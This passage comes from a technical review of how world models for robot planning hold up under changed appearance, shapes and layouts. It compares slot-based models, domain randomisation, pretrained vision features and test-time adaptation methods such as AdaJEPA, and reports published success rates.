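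The researchers also varied the quality of the slots while keeping the predictor and planner fixed. Planning success on Push-T had a correlation of 0.96 with how well the slots separated the objects, although the gains levelled off once the slots were good. Good object states can therefore explain the planning results without a causal training objective.

When the appearance of individual Push-T objects changed, the slot model kept the highest success rates, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWorldModel's collapsed. The slot model and DINO-WM both use pretrained DINO features, but only the slot model divides the scene into objects. The researchers conclude that the pretrained features seem to be the main source of robustness to changed appearance.

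### Slot-JEPA in new layouts

*Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports planning results in altered environments. The model starts from V-JEPA 2.1, a pretrained video network. It keeps the slots fixed within an episode and predicts masks that show where each slot's content appears in the image. It compares a plan with the goal by estimating how far the contents of each mask would have to move. A memory of earlier transitions provides examples of what actions do.

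The researchers trained and tested on three familiar tasks, then changed the layout of the rooms and mazes or replaced the T-shaped block with another shape. The table gives success rates, in per cent, over 50 trials in which the goal was specified only by an image.

| Task | Slot-JEPA | V-JEPA 2.1 | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Two-Room, new layouts | 90 | 50 | 82 | 52 |
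| Maze | 100 | 94 | 100 | 98 |
| Maze, new layouts | 96 | 86 | 86 | 88 |
| Push-T | 92 | 58 | 74 | 88 |
| Push-T, new shapes | 58 | 46 | 28 | 30 |

Slot-JEPA had the highest success rate in every row. Its advantage under shift is clearest against LeWorldModel, which was four points behind on Push-T but 28 points behind with new shapes. But Slot-JEPA's lead over V-JEPA 2.1, the network it builds on, shrank from 34 points to 12 when the shape changed, so most of that lead came from better planning in familiar conditions. DINO-WM's rise from 50% to 82% in the new room layouts shows that changing a task does not always make it harder.

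Several features other than the slots contributed. Success in the new room layouts fell from 90% to 40% when the model drew random examples from its memory instead of relevant ones. It was 78% when the planner compared masks point by point instead of measuring how far their contents had to move. The distance measure can also account for obstacles, which is especially useful when the walls have moved.

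A separate test with a robot arm roughly shows how much each part added. V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35% of 108 trials. Adding the memory-based predictor raised this to 58%, and adding the slots and the new distance measure raised it to 86%. Because the last step changed two things at once, it does not show how much separating objects helped on its own.

Wen and colleagues do not present their slots as causal variables. One slot may combine several objects or cover only part of one, and the model does not learn a graph of which slot affects which. The results are evidence that a spatial description of the scene, together with a suitable memory and distance measure, is useful.

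### Matching the structure to the shift

In the scene with three blocks, a graph is most useful when one mechanism changes, as when block C is made heavier, and the robot can collect a little new data. A graph also helps with new combinations of objects. If a fourth block joins the chain on an identical spring, a model that applies one learned spring rule to every connected pair can reuse that rule.

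A causal graph cannot give a model a mechanism it has never learned. Changing a block's shape changes how it moves when the robot touches it, which may explain why every model in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* failed when shapes changed. But a heavier block needs only a new input value if f_C takes C's weight as an input and the training blocks had many different weights.

Repainting the blocks leaves all three mechanisms unchanged, so the graph helps only if the encoder still represents the scene correctly. If it misplaces all three blocks, the predictions for A, B and C would all look wrong, and a method that searches for changed mechanisms might make matters worse by relearning three rules that were already correct.

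## Other routes to robustness: varied data, pretrained vision and adaptation

The methods described so far restrict what a latent state contains or how a predictor uses it. Engineers can also keep the architecture unchanged and vary the training data, start from a vision network pretrained on millions of images, or keep updating the model while the robot works. None of these approaches requires identifying the causal variables in the latent state.

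### Varying the training data

Domain randomisation changes the appearance or physics of training scenes at random. In the robot's two recording sessions, table colour predicts how far a block slides because every large block lay on a dark table. If a simulator picks a new table colour at random in every episode, large and small blocks appear on dark and pale tables equally often. Colour then carries no information about size, so using it does not improve the model's predictions. In the linear analysis behind FOCUS, the link g between the spurious variable and the cause becomes zero, and so does the weight λ that training puts on the spurious variable.

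Partial randomisation weakens the link between colour and size but doesn't remove it. Suppose the simulator picks one of the two colours at random in 40% of episodes and keeps the original pairing in the rest. Colour still matches size in 80% of episodes, so a model that detects size poorly can still benefit from using colour. Toso and colleagues randomised 40% of the data for the DINO-WM version that came within 5 points of JEPA-Bisim, but the background in their maze had not predicted anything even before randomisation. Randomisation probably helped there by showing the model a wider range of images.

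Randomisation is therefore more a way to make a model rely on causes than an alternative to the hypothesis. It doesn't force the encoder to discard colour, and a JEPA encoder may still store a background that stays fixed within each episode. As with image edits, the designer also has to choose what to vary.

Editing photographs can vary a robot's training scenes without physically changing the laboratory for every episode, which would be impractical. In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy inside a world model that had learned from recordings of real robots to predict video from actions. A vision-language model judged from the predicted video whether each attempt succeeded. Training needed only a starting image and an instruction, so the researchers could add distractors by editing random objects into the starting images.

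This raised success on the original tasks from 74% to 78%, a difference that chance could explain. Adding new instructions or five more tasks instead of distractors raised it to 81%, so the distractors had no special advantage. The paper shows the improvement in unseen cluttered scenes through example videos but gives no success rates for them. All these tests took place inside the world model, where a policy can succeed by exploiting the model's errors.

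Sharma and colleagues did test the standard version, without the added distractors, on real robots. The policy trained in the learned world model put an aubergine in a sink in 72% of trials and in a basket in 78%. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 4% and 8%, and one trained in a conventional simulator in 32% and 40%. The simulator-trained policy was better than the world-model policy at closing a drawer (74% against 62%). These results show that a policy trained in a learned world model can transfer to a real robot, but they don't measure resistance to distractors.

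### Are world-model errors gaps in the data?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that most world-model errors come from situations and actions that are rare in the training data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks from MMBench2, their dataset of 427 hours of video with actions and rewards. They describe three kinds of error:

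- The encoder and decoder turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. For example, they may reconstruct an unseen maze with the agent in the right place but with the walls of a training maze.
- The predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- A rollout drifts into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image back into a latent state and measures how much the state has changed. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error across 9,000 held-out sequences. In the four tasks where they mapped coverage, the first signal was highest in rarely visited situations.

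To test whether missing data cause the errors or only correlate with them, the researchers also changed the sampling. In the original training, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling all tasks equally, with no new recordings, made the rollouts more accurate and more sensitive to actions.

Planning with the model scored 0.276 on ten unseen tasks without further training, compared with 0.118 for random actions. Fine-tuning on 50 expert recordings per task raised the score to 0.362. Fine-tuning on 50 recordings of random actions lowered the score to 0.228, even though the predicted images became far more accurate. More data therefore helps most when it covers the situations a good plan will visit. These scores are rough, because each comes from three episodes per task.

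The same experiment also points to the encoder gap. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the dynamics model on the random recordings, its predicted videos were still much less accurate than repeating the last frame. When they also fine-tuned the tokenizer (the encoder and decoder), the predictions became more accurate than repeating the last frame. The measure compares pixels, so it depends heavily on the tokenizer, but the result shows that a better dynamics model can't compensate for a tokenizer that misrepresents the scene.

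The data-coverage and causal explanations can both apply to the same failure. In the robot's recordings, colour can serve as a proxy for size only because some combinations of colour and size are missing.

The explanations differ in how much data they imply a model needs. Ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations. If only three of the features are causes, a model that uses just those three needs examples of eight combinations. A causal state could therefore reduce the data needed, but Hansen and Wang did not test this, because their study included no model with a causal state. The study also used only simulated tasks.

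### When pretrained vision helps

A pretrained vision network has been trained on varied images that other people collected. These images show similar objects in many colours and under many kinds of light, so the network's features may depend less on colour and lighting than those of an encoder trained on one robot's recordings.

Early results for world models were discouraging. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) gave DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 frozen features from networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. Across ten simulated tasks, the pretrained features did not speed up learning, and encoders trained from scratch generally did better on unseen colours, sizes and object arrangements. Even encoders pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than those trained from scratch.

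The researchers suspect that the frozen features made rewards harder to predict. On a pendulum task, agents with larger errors in predicted reward tended to perform worse (correlation −0.66), while errors in predicted dynamics had little relation to performance (−0.22).

The test design also favoured training from scratch. The agents trained on 80% of the possible variations and were tested on the other 20%, so training from scratch already exposed the encoder to many colours and sizes, which is in effect domain randomisation.

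Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of test with DreamerV3. In a task where a robot arm picks up objects, the encoder trained from scratch came out ahead on new objects and positions, as in 2024. They then changed the table, which had stayed constant in training, from light to dark wood. The agent with the encoder trained from scratch did worse than random actions, while the agent using DINOv2 with only its last quarter of layers fine-tuned lost 28% of its return.

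In a driving simulator with added fog, rain and darkness, the agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its return under the milder changes and 87% under the stronger ones. The agent with frozen DINOv2 features lost 6% and 33% respectively.

Fine-tuning all the layers removed much of the benefit. The fully fine-tuned networks had the same architecture as the frozen ones, but on the new table they failed like the network trained from scratch. The robustness must therefore have depended on what the networks retained from pretraining, not just on their size or design. Jones and colleagues found that networks that could still classify ordinary photographs after fine-tuning also tended to generalise better.

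A third study supports this narrower reading of the 2024 result. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents trained in one house under three levels of changed appearance. TD-MPC2 with frozen DINOv2 features succeeded in 88%, 82% and 80% of trials, more than with its own learned encoder. The two versions differed in image resolution and number of past frames, so the features may not explain the whole gain. The choice of pretrained network also matters. With PPO, a model-free algorithm, success at the first level was 72% with DINOv2, but at most 47% with I-JEPA and 35% with MAE.

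### CSWAM on real robots

The most extensive real-robot evidence for this route comes from *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a world action model, or robot policy trained jointly with video prediction. *CSWAM* builds on FastWAM, which learns to predict both future video and actions but generates only the actions when the robot is working. It adds frozen V-JEPA 2.1 features, computed from a short history of frames, and a network that learns to predict how those features will change.

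In the full name, "Causal Semantic World Action Model", "causal" means that the policy uses only current and past observations, as in causal masking. The model does not identify causal variables, learn a causal graph or use interventions to find one.

In one simulated experiment, the policies learned 50 two-armed tasks from 2,500 demonstrations in plain scenes and were then tested in randomised ones. FastWAM succeeded in 1.8% of trials and CSWAM in 9.4%. With pretraining on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, the rates were 10.2% and 45.2%. CSWAM's new components helped much more with varied robot data than without it.

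The researchers then tested both pretrained models on a real two-armed robot. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Task | What was new | FastWAM, % | CSWAM, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toys | Surroundings | 65 | 100 |
| Sorting toys | Also lighting and tabletop | 25 | 95 |
| Sorting toys | Also objects and containers | 10 | 75 |
| Folding a towel | Surroundings | 60 | 100 |
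| Folding a towel | Also lighting and tabletop | 5 | 40 |
| Folding a towel | Also objects and containers | 0 | 10 |

The gains are too large to be due to chance, but several components could have produced them. CSWAM has pretrained features, a history of frames and an extra prediction task, all of which FastWAM lacks. In Liu and colleagues' ablations, removing the history lowered success in randomised scenes by only 1.8 points, and replacing V-JEPA with DINOv3 lowered it by only 1.5. However, the models in these ablations had trained on randomised scenes, so the results don't show which component matters when the appearance is new.

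The same group's *JEPA-WAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses V-JEPA features differently. An image generator draws what the completed task might look like, and the policy receives the V-JEPA encoding of that picture along with the written instruction. On a real robot, success fell from 87.3% in familiar scenes to 74.5% with extra distractors, some of them unseen. FastWAM and another leading policy scored at least 27 points lower in the cluttered scenes. This result concerns how the policy represents its goal and does not show that the robot's encoding of its own camera images became invariant.

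Pretrained vision mainly addresses the second claim of the hypothesis, that the encoder still extracts the right variables from images that look new. It doesn't identify which variables matter to the task. DINOv2 features can encode both the wallpaper and the block, so a predictor trained on them can still learn a spurious link between the two.

### AdaJEPA: updating the model after every action

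A model can also learn about a new scene while acting in it. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, add an update to the usual planning loop:

1. Plan towards the goal image and execute the first five actions.
2. Encode the new image and compare it with the latent state that the model had predicted.
3. Take one training step to reduce the prediction error on the five most recent transitions, changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor.
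4. Plan again with the updated model.

The loss for one transition is

‖f(z_t, a_t) − sg(z_{t+1})‖²,

where f is the predictor and sg means that the training step treats the new encoding as a fixed target. This discourages the encoder from collapsing to make prediction easy. The update needs no rewards or demonstrations, and each episode starts again from the original weights.

The original paper reports large gains with new shapes, blur, noise and darkness, but only modest gains when the block or the painted target turned red. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) reran the same models and compared AdaJEPA with two repairs that keep the weights fixed during use. The table gives percentage success rates, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes, with a planner that improves its action sequence by gradient descent.

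| Push-T condition | Original model | AdaJEPA | Memory repair | Random-restart repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T shape, familiar | 53.3 | 84.7 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| I shape, new | 26.0 | 48.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Small T, new | 42.7 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| Square, new | 23.3 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| Original images | 64.0 | 84.0 | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| Blur | 56.0 | 86.0 | 76.7 | 59.3 |
| Image noise | 64.7 | 82.7 | 74.0 | 68.7 |
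| Red agent | 44.0 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Red target | 34.7 | 49.3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Red block | 11.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 |

(The first four rows use a model trained on four block shapes, and the others a model trained on the T alone.)

Much of AdaJEPA's gain is unrelated to distribution shift. It added 20 points on the original images and 18 on images with noise, which had not harmed the original model. It added 31 points on the familiar T shape but only 13 to 23 on the new shapes. The clearest evidence of extra robustness is its 30-point gain on blurred images.

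For new shapes, updating the predictor alone worked about as well as updating the encoder too. It was less effective for visual changes and new maze layouts, which suggests that part of the error in those cases lay in the encoder.

AdaJEPA did not help with the red block, and Lee and colleagues used probes to find out why. The probes could still recover the block's position from the latent state, but they explained only 49% of the variation in its angle, down from 95%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the encoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that their model uses colour to tell the movable block from the fixed target, a cue that was reliable throughout training.

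AdaJEPA's training signal can miss this kind of error. If the encoder outputs the same angle for a red block however the block turns, a predictor can reach zero prediction error by learning that the angle never changes. With no error, training doesn't correct the model, but the planner still can't turn the block to match the goal.

### Repairing a stalled plan with fixed weights

Lee and colleagues question whether the original model's failures came from distribution shift. In 12 of 15 conditions, including familiar ones, at least 96% of failures were stalls, in which the block stayed still while the model kept predicting progress. The gradient planner starts each search from its previous plan. If the agent moves out and back without touching the block, the scene is unchanged, so the planner produces almost the same plan again.

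Both repairs begin before deployment by fine-tuning the model on recordings of its own planner at work, including its failures. These recordings contain no new shapes or altered images. The random-restart repair then begins each search from a random plan. The memory repair stores the prediction error r_i for each action the agent has executed in the episode and corrects later predictions by

Σ wᵢrᵢ / max(1, Σ wᵢ).

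The weight wᵢ is 1 if the planner evaluates the same action in the same latent state, and falls towards zero as the action or state becomes less similar. An action repeated in the same state therefore receives the full correction, so if it failed to move the block last time, the model now predicts that it will fail again.

On the seven shapes in the full study, the memory repair achieved 91% of AdaJEPA's average gain, and random restarts achieved 88%. Under the seven visual conditions, which include the original images, they achieved 72% and 31%. Updating the weights during use therefore matters more when the images change, but a better planning loop can produce much of the apparent robustness to new shapes.

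The diagnosis applies mainly to gradient planners on pushing tasks. With the cross-entropy method, the agent kept moving, but in most failures the block still stayed in place. The memory also added little to fine-tuning with this planner. In mazes, many failures came from the planning objective, which did not reward the detour around a wall. Neither repair helped much with DINO-WM, where AdaJEPA's gain was within the variation between runs.

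Sharma and colleagues tried a different form of adaptation, in which the policy practises inside the world model from a single photograph of the new scene. A real robot's success rate at closing a drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What someone must know in advance | Main cost | Shifts with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
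| Varied data | Which features to vary and which to leave alone | More recordings or simulation | New values of features that varied in training |
| Pretrained vision | Which network suits the task | A larger encoder and careful fine-tuning | New textures, lighting and surroundings |
| Adaptation during use | Which layers to update | An update after each step, and some early mistakes | Blur, new shapes and new maze layouts |
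| Stall repair | That the planner is repeating a failed plan | Practice runs before deployment | New shapes, in pushing tasks |
| Causal structuring | Irrelevant edits, or recorded actions, rewards or several environments | Extra training losses, and the risk of discarding a needed variable | Distractors like those in training, and changes to a single mechanism |

Adaptation takes little computing time. In the AdaJEPA paper's own tests, it added 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning. However, the robot has to act in the new scene before it can learn from it, which is a problem if the first mistake is serious.

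A few results let us compare these routes. In the two-armed simulation, FastWAM succeeded in 91.8% of randomised scenes when its training included 25,000 demonstrations from such scenes. CSWAM, which used pretrained features but trained on demonstrations only from plain scenes, succeeded in 45.2%. However, FastWAM had eleven times as many demonstrations and was tested on the kind of scenes it had trained on. In the house experiment, pretrained features did better than variety added by editing the training images. At the second level of shift, PPO succeeded in 65% of trials with DINOv2 features and 35% with edited images.

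Wang and colleagues compared adaptation with training on more data. An adaptive model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded in 60.8% of trials on familiar shapes, while a non-adaptive model trained on 16,000 recordings succeeded in 43.5%. Variety still helped the adaptive model on unseen shapes. When trained on 16,000 recordings in total, it succeeded in 51.9% of trials if the recordings covered four shapes and 45.8% if they covered one.

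Direct comparisons with methods that restrict the latent state are rarer. The JEPA-Bisim paper compared its model with a randomised DINO-WM, and Poudel and colleagues compared WMC and ReCoRe with world models trained on edited images. No published experiment appears to use the same encoder and shift to compare AdaJEPA or stall repair with a model that separates controllable features or learns a causal graph. The tests of pretrained vision and adaptation described here change appearance, shape, layout or physics. None deliberately reverses a correlation between two features that both varied in training, the case where a causal state should have its clearest advantage.
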